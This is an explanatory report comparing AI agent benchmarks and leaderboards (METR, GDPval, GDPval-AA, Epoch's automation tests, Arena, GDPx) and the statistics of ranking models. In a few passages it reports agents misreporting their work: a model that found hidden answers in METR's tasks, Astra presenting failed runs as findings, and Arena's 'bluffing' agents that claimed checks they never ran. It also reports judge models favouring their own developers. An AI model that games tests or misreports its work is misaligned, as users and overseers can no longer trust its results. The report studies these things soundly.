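Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. Although this looks like contamination, METR concluded that the high scores seemed legitimate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of the same type. METR also concluded that a handful of tasks can change a model's time horizon a lot. Only a comparison with the private tasks could reveal how much these few public ones mattered.

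Keeping tasks private also takes continuous effort. Evaluators have to send their tasks to the developer or hosting company that runs the model, and METR requires companies that host open-weight models for it not to retain any data. ARC-AGI-2's test set is only "semi-private" because some outside parties may have seen it. Even when tasks are private, a model can still cheat during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it found hidden answers in METR's tasks.

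The main drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't check them for faults. OpenAI could find the test that required a function called `get_annotation` because SWE-bench's tasks and tests are public. PortBench, which accounts for half of CAISI's software results, may contain similar faults, but as of May 2026 CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of it.

METR reduces this problem by publishing its analysis code and the result of each run while keeping most of the tasks secret. Nguyen and Fithian used this material to fit better curves, and ErnestScribbler used it to test the effect of errors in the human times. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could change the measured rate of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

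## GDPval and the Epoch Automation Reports: experts grade finished work

METR and CAISI mostly use tasks that a program can grade. Much professional work can't be graded this way, because no script can reliably distinguish a good legal memo or slide deck from a poor one. OpenAI therefore paid professionals to compare agents' finished files with a human expert's. Epoch AI gave agents tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results as it would an employee's. Both methods catch faults that automatic tests miss, but neither is precise enough to rank closely matched models.

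### How GDPval works

In one GDPval task, the agent acts as the sound technician for a touring band and has to draw a one-page stage plan as a PDF. The plan needs icons for the amplifiers, microphones and monitors, with lists of inputs and outputs at the top. The drummer sings but doesn't use an in-ear monitor, and the bass player doesn't sing but wants a microphone for talking to the audience. A script could count the inputs more easily than it could judge whether a stage crew could read the plan in a hurry.

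*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, chose the occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished deliverable by a human expert. At least three people reviewed each task. A professional would take about seven hours on average to complete one. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and its main results come from these.

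Another expert in the same occupation grades each task by reading the request and the reference files, ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explaining the ranking. One comparison takes more than an hour. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three experts compare each result with the human deliverable. Each model therefore had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

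Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with experts rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human's. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, so Opus led by about 9 points if both figures count ties the same way. OpenAI designed and paid for the test, and published the result even though a rival's model won.

The experts didn't know which model had produced a file, but some could have guessed. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The models also ran in different software, so the result is strictly a ranking of models together with their software. OpenAI used Claude through Anthropic's app to get its file-creation feature, and gave its own models web search and a code interpreter.

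### Presentation and accuracy

The experts' written explanations show that Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. GPT-5 did best on plain text, and Claude did best on every other type of file, including spreadsheets and presentations.

Patwardhan and colleagues then tested how easily they could fix GPT-5's formatting. They gave it a long instruction to turn each document into images, check every page, correct any errors and avoid needless length. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points, more than half of Opus's lead, although the instruction added nothing to its knowledge of law or nursing.

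How much such faults should count depends on what the work is for. A client will probably send back a report full of black squares, but an analyst who only wants the figures can ignore the squares. A hidden test that checked only the figures would have missed the problem.

A win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Two models with the same win rate could differ a lot in how often they make such mistakes.

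### How often the experts agree

Patwardhan and colleagues score each comparison as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with scores *H₁* and *H₂*, the agreement on that deliverable is

$$1-|H_1-H_2|$$

so they get full credit for the same verdict, half credit if only one of them calls a tie, and nothing for opposite verdicts. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, and its agreement with the experts averaged 65.7%.

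Both figures are closer to chance than they seem. If a model wins 40% of its comparisons and there are no ties, two graders picking winners at random at that rate would agree 52% of the time. For GPT-4o, which won only 12.5%, they would agree 78% of the time, because both would usually pick the human's work. Weak models therefore raise the average agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues do report the highest agreement for the weakest models, so experts comparing two strong models probably agree less than 71% of the time.

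This doesn't mean the experts were careless, since they spent over an hour on each comparison and had to justify their choice. Two good lawyers can reasonably disagree about which of two memos to send to a client.

### How many comparisons a close ranking needs

The agreement rate gives a rough idea of how much grading it takes to separate two models. Suppose that one deliverable in each pair is really better, that there are no ties and that each expert picks the better one with probability *q*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

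$$a=q^2+(1-q)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With *a* = 0.708, an expert picks the better deliverable 82% of the time. If the automated grader's mistakes are unrelated to the experts', its 65.7% agreement with them means it picks the better one 74% of the time.

Now let model A do better work than model B on a share ½ + *δ* of all tasks. Mistakes by the graders pull the observed share towards one half, to ½ + *δ*√(2*a* − 1). For the 95% interval around it to exclude an even split, the number of comparisons, each on a different task, has to be about

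$$n\approx\frac{0.96}{\delta^2\,(2a-1)}$$

| Grader | Picks the better work | Comparisons if A is better on 55% of tasks | Comparisons if A is better on 60% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 380 | 100 |
| Human expert | 82% | 920 | 230 |
| OpenAI's automated grader | 74% | 1,620 | 410 |

These numbers give only a 50% chance of detecting the lead, and an 80% chance requires roughly doubling them. If experts agree only 60% of the time on two strong models, the 920 rises to about 1,920.

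An expert's first review of a model's deliverable took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues price at $86. At that rate, ranking one pair of models with 920 comparisons would take about 1,670 hours and cost $79,000. It would also require 920 tasks, and the public set has only 220. However many times experts regraded those 220, a model would have to do better work on at least about 57% of them to be clearly ahead.

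Opus's 9-point lead over GPT-5 was probably real. Given the measured agreement, and because nine comparisons on one task are not independent, the interval for a difference between two win rates extends roughly 6 points either side. A 3-point lead would have been weak evidence of a real difference.

Such a lead can also matter less in practice than it does on a chart. If a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the work whenever it isn't good enough, the expected time is

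$$T=M+R+(1-w)H$$

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *w* the win rate and *H* the time the professional needs alone. With *H* at 404 minutes, an extra 9 points of win rate saves about 36 minutes per task. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that GPT-5 would make the work 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o would slow it down, because the professional spends so long reading work that has to be redone. The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

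### GDPval-AA: models as judges

Artificial Analysis avoids the expense of expert graders by using language models as judges. Its version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, uses the 220 public tasks and compares models with each other. The first version had one judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Version 2, from June 2026, replaced it with a panel of three and set the human experts' work at about 1,000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The current version, 2.1, anchors the scale by giving a DeepSeek model 1,600 points, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

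Artificial Analysis currently runs every model in the same scaffold, with a code tool, web search and up to 250 steps. One of three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) judges each match. The judge sees the task, the reference files and two anonymous submissions in random order, and picks the better submission. Early matches are spread evenly across tasks, judges and opponents. Later matches mostly pair models with similar ratings, because a match between a very strong model and a very weak one reveals little.

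Artificial Analysis turns the verdicts into ratings with Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley-Terry method that allows for unreliable judges. Suppose model A wins 57% of its matches against model B. The ordinary formula puts A 50 points ahead. But if judges pick the better work only 75% of the time, A's work must be better in 64% of the matches, because 0.75 × 64% + 0.25 × 36% = 57%. That puts A 100 points ahead. The correction widens the gaps between ratings but mostly doesn't change the order.

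These are eight of the models in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, each at its best setting:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Expected win rate of Opus 5.5 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 | ±26 | – |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1,857 | ±25 | 51% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,856 | ±27 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,838 | ±23 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,830 | ±27 | 55% |
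| Qwen4 Max | 1,809 | ±24 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,767 | ±18 | 64% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,733 | ±24 | 68% |

The order of the top five models is undecided. Opus 5.5 leads Meta's Muse Wonder Full by 9 points, and even perfect judges would need about 5,700 comparisons on separate tasks to confirm a lead that small. The effort setting matters more than the choice among these five, since Fable 5.2 drops 77 points from its highest setting to the next one down.

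Fable 5.2 had the top score on Epoch's index in November but is fifth here, behind the smaller Sonnet 5.5. No OpenAI model is among the top fifteen entries.

### How model judges can be biased

More comparisons reduce random mistakes but don't correct a judge's consistent bias towards a certain kind of work. The most obvious worry is bias towards the judge's own family of models, and OpenAI's automated grader shows signs of this. Its agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other when it graded other companies' models, and was further off for capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. They recommend human experts for grading and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

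Judges can give the same work very different scores. In *Your benchmarks are lying to you and your judge is to blame*, the software company Tessl reports that on one set of runs Claude Opus gave its own work 96.5, while Claude Sonnet gave it 94.5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 89.2. Tessl warns of an upward bias of 4 to 5 points when Claude models grade Claude's work. But GPT-5.5 also scored its own work lower than the other two judges did, and Opus scored GPT-5.5's work highest. Part of the 7.3-point gap between Opus and GPT-5.5 may therefore come from GPT-5.5 being strict and Opus being lenient, which wouldn't change how the models rank.

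A panel of three judges helps, but it doesn't protect every company equally. As a hypothetical example, if each judge added 6 percentage points to the win rate of its own developer's models, the two biases would cancel on average in matches between Anthropic and OpenAI. In matches between Anthropic and Meta, only the Claude judge would be biased. It judges a third of the matches, so Anthropic would gain 2 percentage points, which would turn an even contest into a lead of about 14 rating points. That is more than Opus 5.5's actual lead over Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developers have no judge on the panel, so a bias of this size would be enough to decide first place.

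Artificial Analysis looked for self-preference in another of its benchmarks, on legal work, and reports "minimal bias". The judges there checked separate pass-or-fail criteria, which leave less room for taste than a choice between two whole deliverables. On GDPval-AA, OpenAI's models rank low even though one of the judges is an OpenAI model, which is also some evidence against a strong bias.

Judges might also reward length or a polished look. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked models on tests with known correct answers, both by accuracy and by pairwise comparison, and the two rankings agreed strongly. Style is therefore unlikely to dominate when one answer is right and the other wrong. This is less reassuring about the stage plan, where two agents can get every microphone right and the judge still has to prefer one drawing.

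Artificial Analysis deals with this in its newer office-work test, AA-Briefcase, by scoring presentation separately from content. A judge first checks the facts and conclusions against a pass-or-fail list. Judges then compare two submissions on the quality of the analysis, and separately on presentation. The published rating combines all three, but a buyer who doesn't care about presentation can still see where a model's points came from.

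### Epoch's own work as a test

GDPval tasks are easier to start than most real work, because the request contains everything the agent needs. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length and left out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark also excludes work that involves talking to other people or using a company's own software.

Epoch's researchers tried to make their tests more like an actual job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how, in February, Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks that Epoch's staff had done. The agents failed all three. The Epoch Automation Reports of October 2026 extended this to 11 tasks and six models. The tasks cover graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got about the same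 background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch graded the results with rubrics that list what it would expect from an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so 65% doesn't mean they did about two-thirds of the job. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it.

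In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher reading the report would see that its main conclusion was wrong, but a test that only checked whether the experiment had run and the report existed would have passed it.

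Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch's style. Its chart contained far too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. That criticism is fair by Epoch's standard, but the grades depend heavily on one organisation's taste. A trade magazine that likes dense charts might have ranked the two differently.

In November, Hong repeated the exercise with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of them, including the two leaders of Epoch's index, met the standard for employees.

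### What eleven tasks can show

Eleven tasks are enough to show that a model falls well short of the standard. If a model averages 65% on 11 tasks and its task scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for its average runs from about 52% to 78%, far below 100%. The models also failed in similar ways, doing worse on open-ended work that required judgement than on coding and data analysis.

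The same 11 tasks provide very little evidence about which of two good models is better. If the differences between the models vary as much from task to task, a lead of less than about 13 points could be chance. If two equally good models compete on 11 tasks without ties, one will win at least seven about 55% of the time. A model would have to win 10 of the 11 for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The tie at 65% is therefore compatible with a real difference of 10 points in either direction. Each model also made only one attempt, so a second run could have broken the tie.

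Epoch's choice of tasks also affects the conclusion that no model is good enough. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 can usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is reasonable if the aim is to find what AI can't yet do. But models will keep falling short on a test that drops each task once a model masters it, and the dropped tasks may include some on which one model had pulled ahead of another.

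Epoch's method would be hard to scale up because someone has to write a rubric and prepare background material for each task, then read every result closely. Testing six models on 11 tasks already produces 66 results. A company could still use the method for a few of its own tasks.

### Which jobs to test

Which model leads also depends on the kind of professional work. Astra and Fable 5.1 had tied on Epoch's tasks, but in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported scores of 33.2% for Astra and 26.2% for Fable 5.1 on GDP.pdf, the long-document test in its index.

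GDP.pdf counts a task as passed only if the answer meets every criterion, and tasks have almost 13 criteria on average. If a model met each criterion independently, Astra's score would require a success rate of about 91.7% per criterion and Fable's about 90.0%. A difference of about 1.7 percentage points per criterion thus becomes a lead of 7 points on the test. With 100 tasks, that lead could be partly chance. GDP.pdf is also weak evidence about agents, because the model answers in one turn and has no tools.

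In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing occupations by their share of GDP, as OpenAI did. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on their own benchmark of high-value technical and financial work. OpenAI's choice makes sense for someone who wants to know how AI could affect the whole economy, but it suits an individual employer less well. A law firm, for example, cares about the tasks for lawyers, and GDPval's public set has only five of those. If two models were equally good, one would still beat the other on all five about 6% of the time.

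## Arena leaderboards: users vote between agents

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website that collects millions of verdicts from anonymous members of the public, who bring their own requests. They judge more quickly than GDPval's professionals, who spend more than an hour on each comparison. Arena began as an academic project in 2023, and by October 2026 it was a company valued at $3.1 billion, according to Arena (2026). Most of its leaderboards rank models by votes between two answers, but on its agent leaderboard each user sees only one agent.

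### Votes on the chat and coding boards

On the original chat leaderboard, a user types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The user picks the better answer or calls a tie, and a Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into ratings. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues) describes the aim as measuring "the ultimate end-to-end metric: human satisfaction".

On the coding boards, users also vote between two results, which are websites or applications. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists separate rankings for single web pages, applications with several files and, since July 2026, full-stack applications, which also need a server and a database. Some entries run in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, so these boards partly rank the combination of model and scaffold.

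### How the agent board works

In Agent Mode, the user gives a job to one model that can search the web, run commands and write files. Arena picks the model at random and doesn't reveal its name, even after the user gives feedback (Arena, 2026). A session can last hundreds of turns.

The score is the average of four equally weighted signals. Task completion depends on whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove". Praise versus complaint compares the positive and negative remarks in the user's messages. Steerability measures how rarely users have to correct the model and how well it responds when they do. Bash reliability measures how rarely the model's terminal commands fail through its own mistakes.

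For each signal, Arena estimates how much better a model does than the average model. If *Ȳₘ* is the average outcome of sessions with model *m*, and there are *M* models, the basic calculation is

$$\text{effect of } m=\bar Y_m-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\bar Y_k$$

with extra weight on recent sessions. A new model changes the average and therefore everyone's score, but not the order of the others.

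Random assignment is a strength because models get easier tasks or friendlier users only by chance, which would not be true if people chose their own agent. But it doesn't determine who stays to give feedback. A user who gives up without clicking anything doesn't count towards task completion, and a bad model probably loses more users this way. Arena may also switch to another model when a response is likely to break the session, which could hide some of the first model's failures.

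Two of the signals originally had a serious fault. Until September 30, steerability measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a correction, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. The bash signal had the same problem until October 12. The new definitions measure ability better, but they changed many models' ranks, so a change in rank between summer and autumn may be due entirely to the new definitions.

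### Ranks and ties

Arena's leaderboards give each model a score with a 95% interval, a raw rank by score, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval is above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

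This rule produces too many ties. Suppose models A, B and C score 1,300, 1,285 and 1,270, each with an interval of ±10 points. A's rank spread is 1–2 and C's is 2–3, so they count as tied, even though A's entire interval is above C's.

### The agent board in December 2026

These are ten of the 76 entries that Arena (2026) listed on December 6:

| Place | Model and effort setting | Index | Task completion only | Median cost per task |
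|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1,432 | 1,333 | $11.57 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1,359 | 1,312 | $8.11 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh), preliminary | 1,315 | 1,300 | $2.86 |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1,307 | 1,289 | $2.38 |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1,289 | 1,262 | $5.05 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1,280 | 1,238 | $2.44 |
| 7 | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1,277 | 1,284 | $6.95 |
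| 8 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1,273 | 1,256 | $10.51 |
| 10 | GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 1,238 | 1,225 | $1.08 |
| 13 | GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 1,228 | 1,227 | $4.25 |

The points don't come from head-to-head votes, so a 50-point lead doesn't necessarily mean a 57% win rate. Fable 5.2's lead over second place is larger than second place's lead over fifth. On task completion alone, it leads Opus 5.5 by only 21 points, so most of its lead comes from the other three signals. Opus 5.5 scores 79 points lower at "high" than at "max", which is more than the gap between Opus 5.5 at "max" and Sonnet 5.5.

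The order was much less clear in the summer. In August, when Arena still reported scores as percentages above the average model, the top three entries were within 0.24 points (Arena, 2026). The leaderboard had about 1.8 million sessions and 49 models, or roughly 37,000 sessions per model. If a tenth of those sessions ended with a click and about half the clicks were approvals, the confidence interval for the difference between two models' completion rates would be about ±2.3 points. Averaging four signals would narrow the interval, but not nearly enough to separate the top three.

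How models rank also depends on the kind of task. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of November 22, GPT-6.2 Astra was sixth, 34 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but on the overall board in December it was 49 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

### Who the users are and what they ask for

Arena's users choose to visit a site for trying out AI models, and Arena doesn't select them to represent any profession. In one week in the first half of 2026, they gave agents 160,480 tasks. About 26% were writing or debugging code, and research, planning, and image or video work made up about 10% each. In roughly a quarter of the sessions, the agent used no tools, so those sessions provide little evidence of agentic capability. In August, Arena added separate rankings for code, work and chat.

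Anonymous voting is also vulnerable to manipulation. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that about a thousand votes could change the ranking in a simulated copy of the chat leaderboard. The copy had no defences, so the result doesn't show how well the real site resists an attack. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal.

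### Style and length

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. Arena's correction, called style control, adds the difference in style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With one style feature *x*, such as length, the probability *P* that A beats B becomes

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{\ln 10}{400}\,(R_A-R_B)+\gamma\,(x_A-x_B)$$

The fit estimates the ratings *R* and the effect of style, *γ*, together from all the votes. Suppose model A's answers are longer than model B's, and A beats B 57% of the time, a lead of about 50 points. If length alone would win 54% of votes between equally good models, it accounts for 28 of those points, and A's corrected lead is about 22.

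Arena uses the same technique for two other biases that it found in votes from converted chat sessions. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation.

The correction does not distinguish longer answers that won because they were padded from those that won because they were more complete. If good models write longer answers because they cover more, the correction unfairly lowers their scores. Style also has different effects on different boards, and in August 2025 Arena stopped applying the correction by default to its search ranking while it studied those effects. The formula for the agent board has no style term, so users may still praise an agent for a confident, well-formatted summary of mediocre work.

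In July 2026, Arena tested more directly whether voters reward false answers. It used search agents to check over 2 million factual claims from the chat and search boards. Models' ratings for factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with their ratings from votes. When Arena gave accuracy more weight, OpenAI and Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level.

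Claude and Gemini models also hold the first six places on the agent board. Users there may be rewarding the same pleasing but less accurate style, or these models may be better agents. The accuracy test can't show which is true because it covered chat and search answers, not agent tasks. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* also warns that the checking is "very pedantic".

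### Approving work that nobody has checked

Users can read two short answers in a minute, but few will read all of the about 1,000 lines of code that agents on Arena write per coding session. Three of the four signals depend on what the user thinks of the work, so an agent can score higher on them by hiding a failure.

Suppose agent A finishes 70% of its tasks and admits when it fails, while agent B finishes 60% but always claims success. If users catch half of B's false claims, they approve 70% of A's work and 80% of B's, so B, the worse agent, ranks higher.

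Arena has found that agents present incomplete work as complete when they could have disclosed that part of it was missing, which it calls "bluffing". In October it introduced a separate Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. Arena (2026) reports that even frontier models claimed to have run checks they had never run. False claims of completion lower a model's score on that index but are not one of the four signals in the main ranking, so a buyer should look at both.

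### Choosing the best of several variants

Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena under false names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. A developer could publish only the best variant and keep the other scores secret. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to Arena about how rarely its own model appeared.

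Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Let *σ* be the standard error of each score and *τ* the standard deviation of the real differences between variants. If both follow normal distributions, the best of *N* scores exceeds the average variant by about

$$e_N\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2},\qquad\text{of which}\qquad \frac{e_N\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\ \text{is luck}$$

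Here *e_N* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. Scores in the study typically have a 95% interval of ±20 points, which gives a *σ* of about 10.

| Variants tested | *e_N* | Gain if all are identical (points) | Gain if real differences have *τ* = 10 (points) | Part of that gain due to luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 22 | 11 |
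| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 28 | 14 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 32 | 16 |

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site by submitting the same Cohere model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In their own simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. By the formula, a gain that large would require the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between variants.

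A variant can also win more votes without being better at anything else. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Arena's reply and its new rules

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain shrinks to zero as new users vote. It also points out that the identical models' two scores have overlapping intervals, and that any developer may test variants.

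The two sides disagree less than they seem to. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the formula gives a gain of 14 points for the best of 50 identical variants, close to LMArena's 11. The intervals overlap, so the 17-point difference could be chance, but a developer who may choose between the two scores still benefits from such chance differences. Fresh votes remove the bias, but slowly if Arena pools them with the old ones. After 2,000 fresh votes on top of 3,000 old ones, about 7 of the 11 points would remain.

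LMArena is right that choosing the best candidate can give users a better model. In the table, half of the 28-point gain for 27 variants is real. Whether that half reflects greater ability or a better fit with Arena's voters depends partly on how developers use Arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on more Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, which uses similar questions. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the extra data had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that this doesn't measure the effect on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge.

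Arena tests some models anonymously before release. Since September 2025, it has marked these models' scores as "preliminary" until they receive enough new votes. By April 2026, its rules for early public releases required developers to confirm in writing that the model on Arena was the one they would release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

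Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private score and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena's newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows several variants, shares their results privately and lets developers withdraw them. Readers can now see which scores may be inflated, but not how many variants a developer tried.

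### Arena and OWE-Bench

Seven models appear both on Arena's agent board and in the earlier table for OWE-Bench, the set of long engineering tasks that a program grades. Counting only these seven, and using Arena's scores at the "max" setting or, for Carbon, "high", their places are:

| Model | Arena agent board | OWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 | 6 |
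| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 4 |

The two rankings agree on the order of 14 of the 21 pairs of models, and their rank correlation is 0.46. With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. These were also the top seven models on OWE-Bench, so some disagreement about their order is expected. But both rankings put Fable 5.2 first by a wide margin.

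Both OpenAI models do better on OWE-Bench than on Arena. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the Intelligence Index when it came out in November (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but it is 13th on Arena's agent board. OpenAI's models may be better at finishing a well-defined job than at pleasing the person who asked for it. The length of the work could also explain part of the gap, since an OWE-Bench attempt can take eight hours, while the median Arena task takes these models about 12 to 24 minutes.

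### What users notice that tests miss

A fixed benchmark gives every agent complete instructions and no further input. Arena's users often hand over a whole job at the start and take back control after the first result, so an agent has to handle incomplete requests and users who change their minds. Agents lose points on Arena for misunderstanding corrections, which most of the benchmarks in the earlier sections don't include.

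Users also bring new tasks every day, so a developer can't train on the exact questions in advance, although it can train on similar ones. Because the sessions are real, Arena can measure the full cost of a job. It found that some models with lower list prices cost more in practice, because they take more steps or because users need more turns to get what they want.

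## November 2026: practitioners' impressions of three new models

Arena's users judge an agent without knowing its name, but people on social media and blogs know each model's name, price and developer, and they read one another's verdicts while forming their own. In November 2026, many of these verdicts on three new models differed from a benchmark's results. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later. Many users praised Neon, some calling it the best model in the world, and disparaged Astra. On November 26, the research firm SemiAnalysis published new results from its own benchmark, GDPx, in which Astra ranked first, Fable 5.2 second and Neon sixth.

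### The GDPx benchmark

GDPx has 206 tasks in eleven fields, among them chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, quantitative trading and software engineering. Two of the fields concern AI itself. "Recursive self-improvement" covers work that helps build better AI, and "alignment" covers whether an agent behaves as people want. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* lists 14 specialist companies as partners on the tasks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say they chose fields where they expect the best models to earn back their high price, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate.

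The tasks are so hard that the best model at the start of November, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 12.0%. This leaves plenty of room for better models to stand out, but nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, so those two of the eleven fields barely helped to rank the models at that point.

By November 26, Astra had 19.3%, Fable 5.2 had 16.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9% and Neon had 10.1%. Astra's lead over Fable is 2.9 points, or about six tasks. If each model attempted each task once, with a pass or a fail as the result, and the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of that lead would be

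$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.193\times0.807+0.164\times0.836}{206}}\approx0.038$$

or 3.8 points, which is more than the lead itself. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Comparison | Lead (points) | Lead (tasks) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra over Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 6 | −4.5 to 10.3 |
| Astra over Neon | 9.2 | 19 | 2.4 to 16.0 |
| Fable 5.2 over Neon | 6.3 | 13 | −0.2 to 12.8 |
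| Carbon over Neon | 0.8 | 2 | −5.1 to 6.7 |

These intervals are rough. GDPx grades finance and law as pass or fail by default, which suggests that it gives partial credit in some other fields. Partial credit and repeated attempts would both make the intervals narrower, and so would a paired comparison if the models tend to pass the same tasks. Weighting fields equally when they differ in size could make the intervals wider. But pairing alone would not make Astra's lead over Fable statistically significant. With one attempt per task and no partial credit, Astra would need to have passed every task that Fable passed, plus six more.

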